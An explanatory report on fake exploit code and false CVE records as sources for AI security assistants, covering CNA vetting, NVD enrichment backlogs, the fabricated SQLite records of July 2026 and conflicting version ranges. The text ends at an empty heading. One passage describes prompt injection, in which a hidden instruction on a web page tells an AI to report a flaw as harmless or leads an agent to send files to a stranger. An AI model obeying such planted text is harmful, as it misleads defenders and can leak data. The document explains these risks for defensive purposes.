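# Fake exploit code and false vulnerability records as sources for AI security assistants

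## How vulnerability information is published and how an assistant uses it

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker do something its makers did not intend, such as read private data or take over a machine. Security teams learn about new vulnerabilities mostly from public sources. The main one is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a catalogue founded in 1999 that gives each flaw its own record and number. Other sources include software makers' notices, databases that copy and extend the CVE records, explainer pages, and exploit code that anyone may post on the code-hosting site GitHub. Many teams now ask an assistant, a language model that answers using text retrieved from these sources. Some use agents, which can also run commands and change systems.

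Some public vulnerability records describe flaws that do not exist, some exploit code attacks the person who runs it, and accurate information can lose a version number or a caveat when one site copies it from another. Whether an assistant passes these problems on depends first on what people checked before the text reached it, and partly on the model.

### From a report to a CVE record

Much of the trouble comes from the volume of vulnerability records. *CISA’s CVE program shake-up* (O'Flaherty, 2026) reported more than 67,000 new records by mid-September and a forecast of 96,000 for all of 2026, and attributed the volume to AI-assisted research. The total had already passed 100,000 by mid-November, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026).

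Someone who finds a memory error in, say, a small open-source library that reads image files and wants a CVE number for it has to approach a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that may assign numbers and publish records. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) lists software makers, open-source projects, national response teams, vulnerability databases and bug-bounty companies as examples. The CNA with the closest claim to the product, usually its maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. A database that receives a request therefore looks for that CNA first. According to VulDB's *CVE Numbering Authority* page, VulDB asks that CNA to accept, reject or dispute the report, and hands the case over if it accepts.

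The volunteers behind the image library are not a CNA, so the request goes to MITRE, the non-profit that maintains the CVE programme and serves as its CNA of last resort. Members of the public can submit requests through a web form, where they have to name the affected product, categorise the flaw and state a good-faith belief that it is new and valid. Before publishing a record, MITRE assesses "to the extent practical" whether there is reasonable evidence that the flaw exists and whether its essential details are public.

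The US standards agency NIST describes a CNA's vetting as deciding how many vulnerabilities a request contains and whether they are eligible for numbers. Under the current rules, in force since 25 August 2026, CNAs are expected to use "experience and judgment" where necessary to decide whether a flaw exists, and should agree when a maker finds its own product vulnerable. The 2024 edition, quoted in Semgrep's *The CVE program's new rules*, required "reasonable evidence" to assign a number. Some CNAs add their own criteria. For instance, the Erlang Ecosystem Foundation's *CVE Criteria* require the flaw to be in a released product, not just in a development branch.

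No step in publishing a vulnerability record requires anyone to reproduce the flaw, according to *Someone posted 55 vulnerabilities in days. 54 were AI-invented*, a news report from The Next Web prompted by fabricated records for the database engine SQLite in July 2026. The Oracle engineer Alan Coopersmith made the same point, describing CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) as "often not in a position of being able to verify the report".

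Some CNAs do test reports. A maker that assigns CVE numbers to flaws in its own product has the source code and the engineers who wrote it. Verification is weakest when the maker takes no part, and those cases go to MITRE. It expects such records to cover lower-risk software with limited distribution, and it favours breadth over detail. For the second half of 2026, MITRE has planned technology to help triage claims, the only one of its planned changes that bears directly on whether a stranger's report is true. The other two are a way to verify by internet domain that a request comes from the maker and a form that collects better data at the outset.

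The rising number of vulnerabilities also affects how they are recorded. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* (2026) from August describe a CNA that had grouped several vulnerabilities into one record, citing rising numbers and efficiency. Participants objected that security tools need to identify each flaw separately. They also discussed a pilot to take on frontier AI researchers as CNAs, with extra expectations. A month later CISA, the US cybersecurity agency that sponsors the programme, proposed changes to the programme's governance, participation, data infrastructure and record content.

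A CNA can withdraw a published record by marking it "rejected", after which nobody should use it. If the maker or another authority challenges the flaw's validity, the record can stay public with the tag "disputed". MITRE notes that disputes are more common after publication than before. A false record about the image library would therefore probably circulate before the volunteers challenged it, if they noticed it at all.

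### What NIST and CISA add

The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which NIST runs, automatically copies the record within about an hour of publication. A record's presence in the NVD is therefore evidence only that a CNA published it, although many readers take the government web address as an endorsement.

NIST may then enrich the record. According to NIST's *CVEs and the NVD Process*, an analyst reads the record's references, searches the web for others, and assigns a weakness type. If the record lacks a CVSS score, which rates severity from 0 to 10, the analyst adds one. The analyst then lists the affected products and versions in machine-readable form, and a colleague checks the result. All of this relies on public material. If the only public material about the image library is the finder's own write-up, the added details are based on that write-up, and the score reflects how serious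 the flaw would be if it were as described.

Vulnerability records are hard to score consistently. For the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST's Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026), two specialists scored each of 69 records. Their assessments of the properties that determine the score matched for eight records.

Until early 2024, NIST generally kept up with new records. That February, its enrichment contract lapsed and the work nearly stopped. NIST signed a new contract in May and promised to clear the backlog by the end of September. The Inspector General estimated that this required processing about 6,200 records a month, but NIST had never processed more than 5,000 in a month, and the new team was not fully trained until November. The backlog grew from about 13,000 records in June 2024 to over 27,000 at the end of 2025.

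On 15 April 2026 NIST gave up the aim of enriching everything. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had risen by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that even a record year, with nearly 42,000 records enriched, had not been enough. Three groups now have priority:

- flaws in CISA's catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit, with a target of one business day;
- flaws in software that the federal government uses;
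- flaws in "critical software" as Executive Order 14028 defines it, which covers, among other things, programs that run with elevated privileges or control access to data.

NIST may not always meet the one-day target, since the Inspector General found that it missed a similar one for 34% of 226 exploited flaws between February 2024 and December 2025. Records outside the three groups still appear in the NVD, labeled "lowest priority", and users can request enrichment by email. The image library's record could easily be one of these. NIST also no longer routinely adds its own severity score when the CNA has supplied one, and it re-examines a changed record only when it knows that the change materially affects the enrichment.

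The current size of the backlog depends on which records are counted. The day before the change, the NVD's public dashboard showed 32,495 records awaiting analysis and 94,546 deferred. On the day itself, it showed 3,255 awaiting analysis and 123,755 under a new heading, "Not Scheduled" (Jericho, 2026, *NVD Gives Up*). NIST had moved every backlogged record from before March 2026, nearly the whole queue, into a category with no date attached. The "Not Scheduled" count then fell in steps of just under 20,000, reaching 46,788 on 7 May. *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability* (Jericho, 2026) treats the missing 76,967 records as a mystery. The most likely explanation is that NIST relabelled them. It had announced that it would move records deferred in 2025, in batches, to "Modified After Enrichment", the heading for records that changed after its analysts had dealt with them.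 If so, about 47,000 unscheduled records is the best recent figure for the backlog, which has probably grown since May.

The share of each month's new records with a severity score from the NVD itself fell from over 90% in early 2024 to about an eighth by mid-2026, according to the writer Dror Poleg. Part of the fall is deliberate, because in June 2025 NIST stopped rescoring flaws that other parties had already scored. Most records still have a score, but it usually comes from whoever reported or published the flaw, with no second assessment.

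The status table from NIST (2022), updated in April 2026, shows that the NVD's programming interface still gives software the old labels. It returns "Deferred" for "Not Scheduled" and "Analyzed" for "Enriched". An assistant could easily present "Analyzed", wrongly, as a finding that the flaw is real.

CISA runs a second enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, which it launched in May 2024 during NIST's stoppage. Its analysts add severity scores, weakness types, references and a rating of how urgently to act. In December 2024 they stopped writing statements of affected products, partly because these took so long, which left NIST as the only federal source of them. Both agencies have plans for enrichment, but neither plan adds a test of the flaw itself. CISA has since said that it wants to scale up such work by expanding the role of Authorized Data Publisher, under which an organisation adds data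 to records that others have published. NIST is building an AI tool, V-etalon, to help with enrichment, according to its *Shaping the NVD for the Future*.

### Copies, advisories and exploit code

Developers rarely look up a product in the NVD. They want to know whether the version of a package they have installed is affected, and the GitHub Advisory Database serves that purpose. It takes in CVE records and advisories that project maintainers write on GitHub. GitHub's staff review some of these and match them to packages, and the database includes the rest with a label marking them as unreviewed. A reviewer may well catch a package name that does not exist or an implausible version range, but reviewing a description does not show that the bug can be triggered. OSV, a database that Google runs, combines GitHub's advisories with those from many other sources in a single format.

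Software makers publish advisories about their own products. They are usually the best informed about those products, but they also decide what to leave out. MITRE mentions CNAs that apply a "bug bar", assigning numbers only to flaws above a certain level of risk, so a flaw may exist without a record.

Nobody has to approve the last kind of material before it is published. Anyone can post a proof of concept (PoC), code meant to show that a vulnerability can be triggered, and attackers have run campaigns of PoCs rigged to harm whoever runs them. Bloggers, security companies and automated sites add commentary, much of which paraphrases the CVE record. Ten pages may therefore make the same claim about the image library because all ten derive from one unverified report. An assistant that counts each page as confirmation will be far too confident in that claim.

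### How retrieval works

A language model's training data stops at a fixed date, so answering questions about a flaw that became public last week requires retrieval, in which software fetches documents when a question is asked and gives them to the model. For example, an analyst might ask whether the image-library flaw affects a company's web server.

The system first turns the question into a search query, perhaps by extracting the CVE number and the library's name. It then searches an index or the web for matching words, or for passages of similar meaning by comparing lists of numbers that represent each text. Next it ranks the results, normally by how well each passage fits the question, so a fabricated advisory that repeats the right CVE number and jargon scores very well. The system then adds the top passages to the model's input alongside the question. It often splits long documents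 into pieces and includes only some of them, so it may leave out the note that marks a record as disputed. Finally, the model writes an answer using both the passages and its training.

Researchers can roughly measure how much of an answer comes from retrieved text and how much from the model's own knowledge. In *LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)*, Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang (2025) compared a model's internal number patterns for the question, the retrieved text and the answer, and calculated how much of the answer's pattern each source could account for. In one example, they traced 61% of the answer to retrieved documents, 13% to the question and 26% to the model's own knowledge. They tested the method on 500 serious vulnerabilities and three fairly small open models, giving each model no documents, the correct NVD entry, a generic page about CVEs, or the description of a different flaw.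 On the larger models, the method told the first three conditions apart with over 95% accuracy. It was less reliable with wrong descriptions, which the researchers present as a limitation and a warning against blind reliance.

The study also defined "valid" retrieval as text from the NVD. A model that faithfully repeated a fabricated NVD record would therefore have counted as well grounded, in the sense that its answer matched its source.

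Prompt injection, in which a model follows retrieved text as an instruction, can do more harm than misinformation. It is possible because the model receives the operator's instructions, the user's question and the fetched pages as one stream of text, with no hard barrier between what it should follow and what it should only read. For example, a web page about the image library might contain a sentence, invisible to human visitors, that tells any AI system to report the flaw as harmless. An assistant that follows this instruction gives a bad answer, while an agent given a different instruction might send files to a stranger.

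### Three kinds of fault, four decisions

A source may be deliberately harmful, such as a malicious PoC or a page containing an injected instruction. Other sources are false without any known harmful intent, such as an exploit that never worked or a record that a bug hunter submitted based on a language model's unverified output. In the remaining cases, the original is correct but a copy is wrong, for example because a database dropped the upper end of a version range or a blogger mixed up two CVE numbers.

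Harmful material is dangerous to handle and should be isolated. A false claim has to be tested against the software it describes, while a bad copy can be resolved by going back to the original. It is often impossible to distinguish deceit from carelessness using the text alone, so a fabricated record should be treated as merely false until there is evidence of a purpose behind it.

Any of these faults can spoil the four decisions that teams use an assistant to make. The first is whether the vulnerability is real, and a wrong answer either wastes a day's work or leaves a hole open. The second is whether an attacker can exploit the flaw on the team's own systems. This depends on versions and settings, so a single miscopied number can make a vulnerable server appear safe. The third is how to detect attacks, and a rule written from a fake exploit will match traffic that no real attacker sends.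 The fourth is how to fix the flaw, where mistakes do more harm as teams move from assistants to agents. The Next Web describes a worrying case in which an agent receives a fabricated record, searches for a function that doesn't exist, and changes working code to fix the supposed flaw.

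## Checking that a reported vulnerability exists

A CVE number means only that a CVE Numbering Authority accepted a report. To find out whether the flaw is real, a team has to check the software or ask its maintainers. In July 2026, a batch of invented flaws in SQLite, a database engine built into browsers and many other programs, stayed in the official databases for up to four days before MITRE withdrew them. The people who exposed them mostly looked up function names and line numbers in the source code, which an assistant with access to the code can also do.

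### Published, disputed and rejected records

A CNA reserves a number, then publishes the record, and may later reject it. Reserved, published and rejected are the only three states, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Records States and Tags*, a podcast episode with two members of the programme's board. A published record can also carry a "disputed" tag indefinitely, but this is not a separate state.

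Normally only the CNA that owns a record can reject it or tag it, and the CVE Program's 2024 rules require it to give a reason for either. Anyone else, including the software's maker, has to persuade that CNA. VulDB, for instance, handles disputes over its own entries and refers all others to the responsible CNA or to that CNA's Root, the organisation that supervises it. Some disputes are never resolved. At one CVE Program board meeting, some participants wanted a group with several perspectives to settle such cases, while others preferred to leave both views on the record for readers to weigh.

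A CNA can also publish a record that it doubts. Under the 2024 rules, a CNA that could not reach a clear decision was supposed to assign a number, so that people could at least discuss the issue. The CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy* lets a CNA of last resort publish a record already tagged as disputed when the evidence does not prove that a flaw exists.

An assistant that works from an old copy of the database misses all later changes to a record's status, and nothing in the old text shows that it is out of date. When MITRE rejected the SQLite records, it replaced each description with a notice that begins "DO NOT USE THIS CVE RECORD" and removed the references. A copy from the day before still has a fluent description, links and often a critical score, while the current record no longer describes the supposed flaw. A disputed tag is even easier to lose. Members of the CVE Program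 must display it with the explanation, but bloggers and companies that keep internal databases have no such duty.

### The SQLite records of July 2026

The SQLite records came from a new GitHub account that had posted 55 advisories. The other advisories covered libraw, which reads image files, and an audio library for small devices. MITRE published records for some of them, with links to the account's own write-ups.

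The security company JFrog examined six of the SQLite records, all of which described a use-after-free, an error in which a program keeps using memory after releasing it. According to *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes* (Berger, 2026), JFrog's researchers downloaded SQLite's official source code and checked each claim against the relevant versions: 3.41.0, which was supposedly vulnerable, and 3.51.2 and 3.51.3, the releases before and after a supposed fix. They then compiled the official releases in isolated containers with AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects memory errors as a program runs, and ran each PoC exactly as published. They also compared the product data in the NVD and the GitHub Advisory Database. The checks supported none of the six claims.

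| Record | Claimed fault | What JFrog found in the code | Result of the PoC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-51302 | `exprComputeOperands()` reads a register after its release | SQLite gained this function only in mid-2025, and releasing a register frees no memory | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51303 | Deleted expressions leave pointers behind; fixed in 3.51.3 | No such pointers exist, and `expr.c` is identical in 3.51.2 and 3.51.3 | Invalid SQL, stopped at the parser |
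| CVE-2026-51300 | A pointer survives deletion, at lines 1012 and 1026 | One line is a comment and the other allocates memory | Ran normally |
| CVE-2026-51297 | `jsonBlobEdit()` uses freed JSON data | The function is absent from 3.41.0 | Stopped at malformed JSON |
| CVE-2026-51296 | `jsonRemoveFunc` frees an object at line 3555 and uses it at line 3575 | The file has 2,706 lines, and the real function has no memory fault | Stopped at the JSON parser |
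| CVE-2026-51304 | Sorting code reads a list after freeing it | The function call has the wrong number of arguments, and SQLite clears the pointer straight after deletion | Sorted the results normally |

Version 3.41.0 dates from early 2023, so the function blamed in CVE-2026-51302 arrived more than two years after the release that supposedly contained it.

Reading the code was more informative than running the PoCs. Three PoCs ran to the end with ordinary results. The other three contained errors that stopped them before SQLite reached the allegedly vulnerable code, so their failure doesn't show whether the flaw exists. A function missing from the code is much stronger evidence against the flaw, at least in the version the report names.

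A report can describe a real flaw but give the wrong version number. Unless someone also checks other versions, that flaw would look much like an invented one. Nair (2026) opened a Fedora Linux tracker entry, *CVE-2026-51296 sqlite*, on 28 July, and the maintainer Petr Khartskhaev closed it as "not a bug" four and a half hours later. Khartskhaev had noticed that the cited lines did match code in the newest SQLite, 3.53.4, and so checked that code too. It had hardly changed since its introduction in 3.45.0. The function returned immediately each time it released memory, so it could not use that memory again, and the PoC did not work.

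JFrog also audited all 55 advisories and judged 54 fabricated. The other described a real bug but included unverified details. Berger gives evidence for only six, so accepting the larger figure mostly means trusting JFrog, but it is consistent with what others saw. Hipp (2026), SQLite's creator, reported in *Fake CVEs against SQLite* that checks of a random sample had found no valid records.

### Who scored the invented flaws

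MITRE reserved the number CVE-2026-51302 on 7 June and published the record on 27 July. The original version, preserved in Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), lists the vendor, product and version as "n/a". Other organisations copied the record within the hour. The log in *CVE-2026-51302* (2026) from NCSC-NL, the Dutch national cyber security centre, begins at 15:41 UTC. The Linux company Red Hat imported the description automatically at 16:01, according to its *CVE-2026-51302 sqlite* (2026).

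The first severity score, 9.8 out of 10, appeared in the Dutch log at about 14:30 UTC on 28 July. The score appears to have come from CISA, although Berger attributes the critical rating to the NVD and adds that CISA agreed. In the change log of the tracking site OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), the 9.8 was added together with the kind of urgency ratings that CISA's Vulnrichment programme supplies. NVD's *CVE-2026-51302 Detail* (2026) lists CISA as the source of the weakness type and has no NIST assessment under the newest version of CVSS. CISA's analysts also recorded that a PoC existed and that attackers could automate the attack. They presumably took both points from the advisory, since nobody had a working exploit.

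Red Hat's rating of 10.0 appeared in the Dutch log at 00:27 UTC on 29 July. Its assessment matched CISA's except that Red Hat thought an attack could affect components beyond SQLite. When Berger looked again on 30 July, Red Hat had lowered the score to 7.6, which is still a serious rating, although the flaw did not exist.

Hipp warned users about the false records at 14:24 UTC on 29 July. Six hours later, the Dutch centre added SQLite 3.41.0 to its log as an affected product. NIST updated another of the six records the same day, and NVD's *CVE-2026-51304 Detail* (2026) then listed affected software and labelled one reference "Third Party Advisory". That reference was probably the fabricated write-up. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-51294* (2026) shows that MITRE published another invented flaw on 30 July.

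MITRE rejected the records on 31 July. According to CIRCL's *CVE-2026-51304 (GCVE-0-2026-51304)* (2026), a copy kept by Luxembourg's incident response centre, MITRE rejected that record at 14:34 UTC because further investigation had found no security issue. Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, believed that MITRE had rejected the whole batch at once, which would include any record in it for the one real bug.

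According to Hipp, MITRE never contacted SQLite's developers and acted on complaints from other people. Under the 2024 rules, CNAs were supposed to make a reasonable effort to notify the maker, but a CNA of last resort could skip this when the maker was not itself a CNA. SQLite is not a CNA, and Hipp does not want to take on the extra process.

The rejection did not reach every copy of the record. OpenCVE showed the withdrawal notice under a headline of "10.0 Critical", apparently because the rejection had removed CISA's score and left Red Hat's original one. OSV's *CVE-2026-51302* (2026), last modified 13 hours after the rejection, still had the full description, the affected version and a score of 7.5 from an unnamed source. OSV's machine-readable entry, which a security tool would fetch, linked to the fabricated advisory and was not marked as withdrawn, so an assistant that relied on it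 would have reported the flaw as real.

Software makers' own data also lagged. CIRCL's page includes summaries of VEX files, in which makers state whether a vulnerability affects their products. The file from SUSE, another Linux company, still rated CVE-2026-51304 "important" more than nine hours after the rejection. Red Hat's file from 4 August listed one product as affected and four as fixed. Red Hat's final statement on another of the records, in *CVE-2026-51300*, was that its own analysis had found its products unaffected and that SQLite had confirmed the flaw was fictitious.

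### Disputes that are harder to settle

The SQLite reports were unusually easy to disprove because they named functions and lines that anyone could look up. In 2025, VulDB published a more mixed set of doubtful records, which Solar Designer discussed with VulDB staff in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq* (2025).

Two of them concerned Bison, a tool that programmers use to generate parsers. Both were already disputed, with notes that nobody could reproduce the fault in Bison 3.8.2 on a Fedora system. One note began, "It is still unclear if this vulnerability genuinely exists." The reporter may have invented the flaw, attributed another project's bug to Bison, or used a different setup.

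The three records for dnsmasq, a program that provides name lookups on small networks, described faults that a malicious configuration file could trigger. Solar Designer objected that most programs assume their configuration files come from a trusted administrator, who can already do worse on purpose. VulDB replied that a web interface might let less trusted people change the settings, and that other tools might depend on dnsmasq not crashing. Reading the code can't settle this, because the disagreement is about who should be able to write the file. A CVE Board member asked VulDB to mark the records as disputed, and VulDB decided to reject them.

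The maintainers of Kamailio, an internet telephony server, learned of four records about their software from the same discussion. VulDB said it always tried to notify makers first. Johansson (2025) recounts in *Questionable CVE's reported against dnsmasq* that the Kamailio team searched its mail and found a message that a core developer had taken for spam. The message did not name Kamailio and came from an unfamiliar server. The team also could not download the configuration files needed to reproduce the fault. An assistant should therefore not treat a maker's silence as agreement, even when a record notes that the maker did not respond.

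Rejection after publication is rare. In runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* (2026), Tod Beardsley counted 40,480 records with 2025 numbers, of which CNAs had rejected 1,648 by 7 January 2026. They rejected 1,545 of those before publication (93.75%, slightly below the 96% in Beardsley's text). They rejected the other 103, about 0.25% of the year's records, after publication, 85 without a dispute and 18 after one. Another 120 records were still disputed, so 87% of all disputed records had not been rejected. A dispute can be a worse sign than it was for 2025 records, since CNAs had rejected 82 of the 187 disputed records from 2024, or 44%.

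These figures cannot show how many false records exist, because they count only the faults that somebody noticed and successfully disputed. Beardsley suggests that most records may be basically sound, but also that the dispute process may discourage people from using it. In the week before it withdrew the dnsmasq records, VulDB said proudly that it had had to reject only 9 of the 5,099 records it had published in 2025 by late October. That figure has the same limitation.

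### An order for the checks

An assistant should do the easiest checks first and leave the one that requires running a stranger's code until last. It would check the supposed flaw in the small image library in the following order.

1. **Fetch the current CVE record from the CVE Program and note the time.** If the CNA has rejected it, the assistant should report that along with the stated reason. If it is disputed, the assistant needs to find out who objects and why. A published record moves on to the next check. Berger counts empty product fields as a warning sign, but a participant in Hipp's forum thread complained that MITRE often fills these fields with "n/a", so they are weak evidence.

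2. **Look at the maintainers' own security page and bug tracker.** An entry there, with a fix, is good evidence that the bug is real. A missing entry means much less. Berger calls SQLite's list of CVEs a gold standard, but the SQLite developers explain on the same page that they do not track CVEs and often learn of them late. They rely on users to report missing ones, so a genuine new record could be absent too.

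3. **Find the cited function and line in the cited version.** The assistant should open the source code for exactly that release. If the function is missing or the file is too short, it should search other releases, as Khartskhaev did, before calling the report false. If the code is there, it has to follow the claimed sequence of events. A real function name is easy to copy into a false report.

4. **Compare the versions before and after the claimed fix.** If the relevant file did not change between them, as with SQLite's `expr.c`, the claim of a fix is wrong or the fix is somewhere else. A report that names no fix cannot fail this check, because a genuine flaw may still be unpatched.

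5. **Run the PoC in isolation, on the cited version.** A crash at the described place is strong evidence for the bug. If nothing happens, the tester should find out whether the PoC reached the relevant code at all, since three of the six SQLite PoCs never did.

An assistant's answer should distinguish a report that the evidence contradicts from one that nobody has confirmed. The evidence contradicts CVE-2026-51302, because the function was missing from the cited version and the described mechanism was impossible. The Bison records are only unconfirmed. A team can close a ticket for a contradicted report but may want to revisit an unconfirmed one if someone publishes better evidence.

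### When the maintainer says it is not a vulnerability

Maintainers usually know their code best, but Johansson, who works on Kamailio, says some makers dispute records just to protect their brand. Hipp told users they could "probably assume" new CVEs against SQLite were fake. That advice was sensible that week, but users who kept following it would miss real flaws. SQLite's own page lists many, including a 2025 integer overflow that lets an attacker who can run SQL commands make the program read past the end of an array.

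Maintainers often accept that a bug exists but deny that it is a vulnerability. This happened in 2026 with curl, a data transfer tool with roughly thirty billion installations. In *a CVE dispute*, Stenberg (2026) explains that curl's check of website certificates wrongly accepted some host names that began with a dot. The ordinary domain name system does not allow such names, so an attacker would need to control how the victim's computer looked up addresses, and would also need a suitable certificate. The curl team fixed the bug on 8 December 2025 and added tests for it. As a CNA, the team decided not to assign a CVE number because an attack would need too many unlikely conditions at once. Stenberg adds that curl avoids CVEs for theoretical problems because each one creates work for security teams around the world.

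The reporter appealed. MITRE raised the case with curl in February 2026, asked for its reasons again in May and June, and on 24 June agreed with curl that the bug did not need a CVE number. An assistant that searched only the CVE list would find nothing, and one that repeated curl's verdict might leave the user thinking that nothing had been wrong. The accurate answer is that the bug existed, curl fixed it, and both curl and MITRE judged it not to be a vulnerability. The bug might still matter to a company that uses unusual host names on an internal network.

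### Using an assistant to check the claims

SUSE told Hipp that it had run many of the SQLite records through Claude, Anthropic's language model, and that Claude had classified them as fabricated. A model can evidently detect fabricated records that CISA and Red Hat had rated as critical. This is plausible because the most important checks consisted of reading code.

The account is second-hand, however, and Hipp does not give the number of records, the version of Claude or the wording of the question. It is also unclear whether Claude had SQLite's source code or judged the reports by their text. If SUSE's selection resembled the full set of 55, a model that answered "fabricated" every time would have been right about 98% of the time. A useful test would mix invented reports with genuine ones, some of the genuine ones having a wrong version number or a broken PoC, and count how many real flaws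 the model dismissed. Until an assistant has been tested this way, it should support each verdict with the version, file and line it looked at, so that a person can confirm the answer in a few minutes.

An assistant should also not reject a report because an AI wrote it. Stenberg's curl project suffered badly from invented reports, with nonexistent functions and made-up debugging sessions, and ended its bug bounty on 1 February 2026. But by October, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) described a large volume of mostly high-quality AI reports, which were good at finding bugs but still weak at judging whether a bug mattered for security. Such reports are likely to pass a check of functions and line numbers, so the harder question is whether the bug gives an attacker anything new, as in the dnsmasq dispute.

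Programs that claim to recognise AI-written text do not help much with either question, because they assess a report's style and not its content. JFrog used one such program, GPTZero, as supporting evidence and found that all the advisories in the GitHub repository seemed to be AI-generated, but by JFrog's own count one of those advisories described a real bug.

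## Reconciling databases that disagree about the same vulnerability

Databases that agree a vulnerability exists can still disagree about which versions it affects, how serious it is and when it became public. The affected versions usually matter most to a team deciding whether to patch a server, and they are among the hardest facts to establish. An assistant should keep every value with its source and date, trust different sources for different fields, and tell the user when it cannot resolve a conflict.

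### How the entries differ

Mandl and Mandl (2026) describe in *The Distributed Open-Source Vulnerability Ecosystem* how vulnerability information changes form as it passes between systems. Databases name software differently and serve different purposes, so even careful entries for the same flaw look different.

| Field | CVE record | NVD | GitHub and OSV | Maker's advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
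| Product name | As the CNA wrote it | A standard product name, called a CPE | A package name in an ecosystem such as npm or Maven | The maker's own name |
| Affected versions | The CNA's list or range, sometimes missing | Ranges attached to the CPE | Ranges that follow the ecosystem's version rules | Often the most precise |
| First fixed version | Sometimes, in the text or the range | Implied by the end of the range | Usually listed | Usually listed, with fixes for older releases |
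| Severity | Optional score from the CNA | NIST's score, the CNA's or both | A score, sometimes from another source | The maker's own rating |
| Dates | First publication in the CVE List | Arrival in the NVD | Publication, plus GitHub's review date | Publication and later revisions |

An assistant can give a wrong answer just because the same software has different names in different places. Mandl and Mandl give the example of Log4j, a Java logging library. The file on disk may be called `log4j-core-2.14.1.jar`, while Maven lists the component as `log4j-core` from the group `org.apache.logging.log4j`, and the NVD uses a CPE for the product `log4j` by the vendor `apache`. An assistant that does not connect these names will miss vulnerabilities in the library, and if it connects the wrong names, it will report them for software that does not have them.

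### Where version ranges go wrong

The start of a version range is usually less certain than the end. Developers know which code change fixed a flaw, and advisories often link to it, but they rarely identify the change that introduced the flaw. *Exploring Early Vulnerability Analysis via Automatic Identification of Vulnerability-Introducing Commits* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that works backwards from the fix. It determines which data the fix corrects or checks, finds the earlier statements that used that data unsafely, and traces them through the project's history. Using it, the researchers reported 16 wrong version entries to the NVD, which confirmed and corrected all of them. These 16 cases don't show how common such errors are.

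Even experts with access to the source code disagree about which versions a vulnerability affects. For *Vulnerability-Affected Versions Identification*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had two experienced annotators trace 1,128 vulnerabilities in nine C and C++ projects. The annotators initially disagreed about 134 of them, or 11.9%. Each vulnerability took about half an hour, so at that rate the first 100,000 CVE records of 2026 would take around 50,000 hours. Automated tools were much less accurate. The best of the 12 tested found the exact set of affected versions for only 44.9% of the vulnerabilities and missed at least one affected version for 31%. The Linux kernel supplied 717 of the 1,128 cases, so the rates may differ for small libraries.

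Linux distributions often backport fixes, which means applying them to an older release so that users can stay on it. The main version number usually stays the same, so a tool that compares only that number will report a patched server as vulnerable.

The notation for version ranges also matters, since "< 1.4.2" excludes version 1.4.2 and "≤ 1.4.2" includes it. It is harder to tell whether a test release is affected, because 1.4.0-alpha.1 comes before 1.4.0 but may or may not contain the final release's fix. According to *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026), some tools count test releases as part of a range, while others ignore them unless the advisory lists them.

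Mandl and colleagues gave five tools and services the same list of packages with exact version numbers and found systematic differences between the results. They ran the test twice on 28 March 2026, confirmed that their reference data had not changed between runs, and got identical results, so chance does not explain the differences. Because the reference was OSV, the test measured how closely each tool agreed with OSV, not whether it was right.

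Sonatype reported 19,945 false positives and 156,474 false negatives across CVE records. The errors included wrong version ranges, older branches left out and fixed versions marked as affected, according to Expert Insights' *Research Reveals Major Flaws In CVE Program*. These counts depend on Sonatype's judgement of which versions are affected, and the company sells vulnerability data, so it benefits if public data looks poor.

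### Testing one installed version

In an invented example, a flaw enters the small image library in version 1.2.0. The maintainers fix it in 1.4.2 and backport the fix to the older 1.3 branch, starting with 1.3.5. A company runs version 1.3.7, built from the maintainers' code, and asks an assistant whether that version is affected.

| Source | Listed as affected | Answer for 1.3.7 |
|---|---|---|
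| Maintainers' advisory | 1.2.0 to 1.3.4, and 1.4.0 to 1.4.1 | Safe |
| CVE record | < 1.4.2 | Affected |
| NVD | ≤ 1.4.2 | Affected |
| GitHub | ≥ 1.2.0 and < 1.3.5, or ≥ 1.4.0 and < 1.4.2 | Safe |
| OSV | Same as GitHub | Safe |

The person who wrote the CVE record knew about the newest fix but not the backport. The NVD's analyst added another error by mistaking the first fixed version for the last affected one. A majority vote would give the right answer here, three to two, but it would have been wrong if OSV had copied its entry from the CVE record instead of from GitHub.

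Now suppose the company had installed the library from a Linux distribution, as package 1.3.2-5, and the distribution had added the fix in 1.3.2-4. All five sources list 1.3.2 as affected, but this package is safe, and only the distribution's own advisory would show that.

CVE-2026-51302, one of the false SQLite records, produced this kind of conflict. The original CVE record did not indicate whether SQLite 3.41.0 was affected, while the Dutch centre's log listed it as affected, although the flaw did not exist.

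### Leaving the comparison to ordinary code

Once an assistant has found the version ranges, it should pass them to an ordinary program for comparison, because version numbers are easy to misread. For example, version 1.10 is newer than 1.9, although it is the smaller decimal number and comes first alphabetically. Most package ecosystems have a standard function that compares versions by that ecosystem's rules, including those for test releases. The function gives the same answer every time, and a team can test it on known cases.

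Some evidence suggests that language models have been weak at this kind of work. *PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 346 tasks from penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. In one type of task, the models had to discard vulnerabilities whose conditions the target did not meet, a decision that often depends on versions. The models did not perform well on any type of task. But the newest Claude model tested was Claude 3.7, so the results are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A better model may compare versions correctly almost every time, but a standard function takes less compute and is easier to check.

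The model is more useful for turning prose into a version range. An advisory might say that a flaw affects "all 1.3 releases before the March update", and someone has to find out which version the March update was. The assistant should show the original sentence next to the range it derived, so a person can catch any mistake before the program uses the range.

### Disagreements about severity

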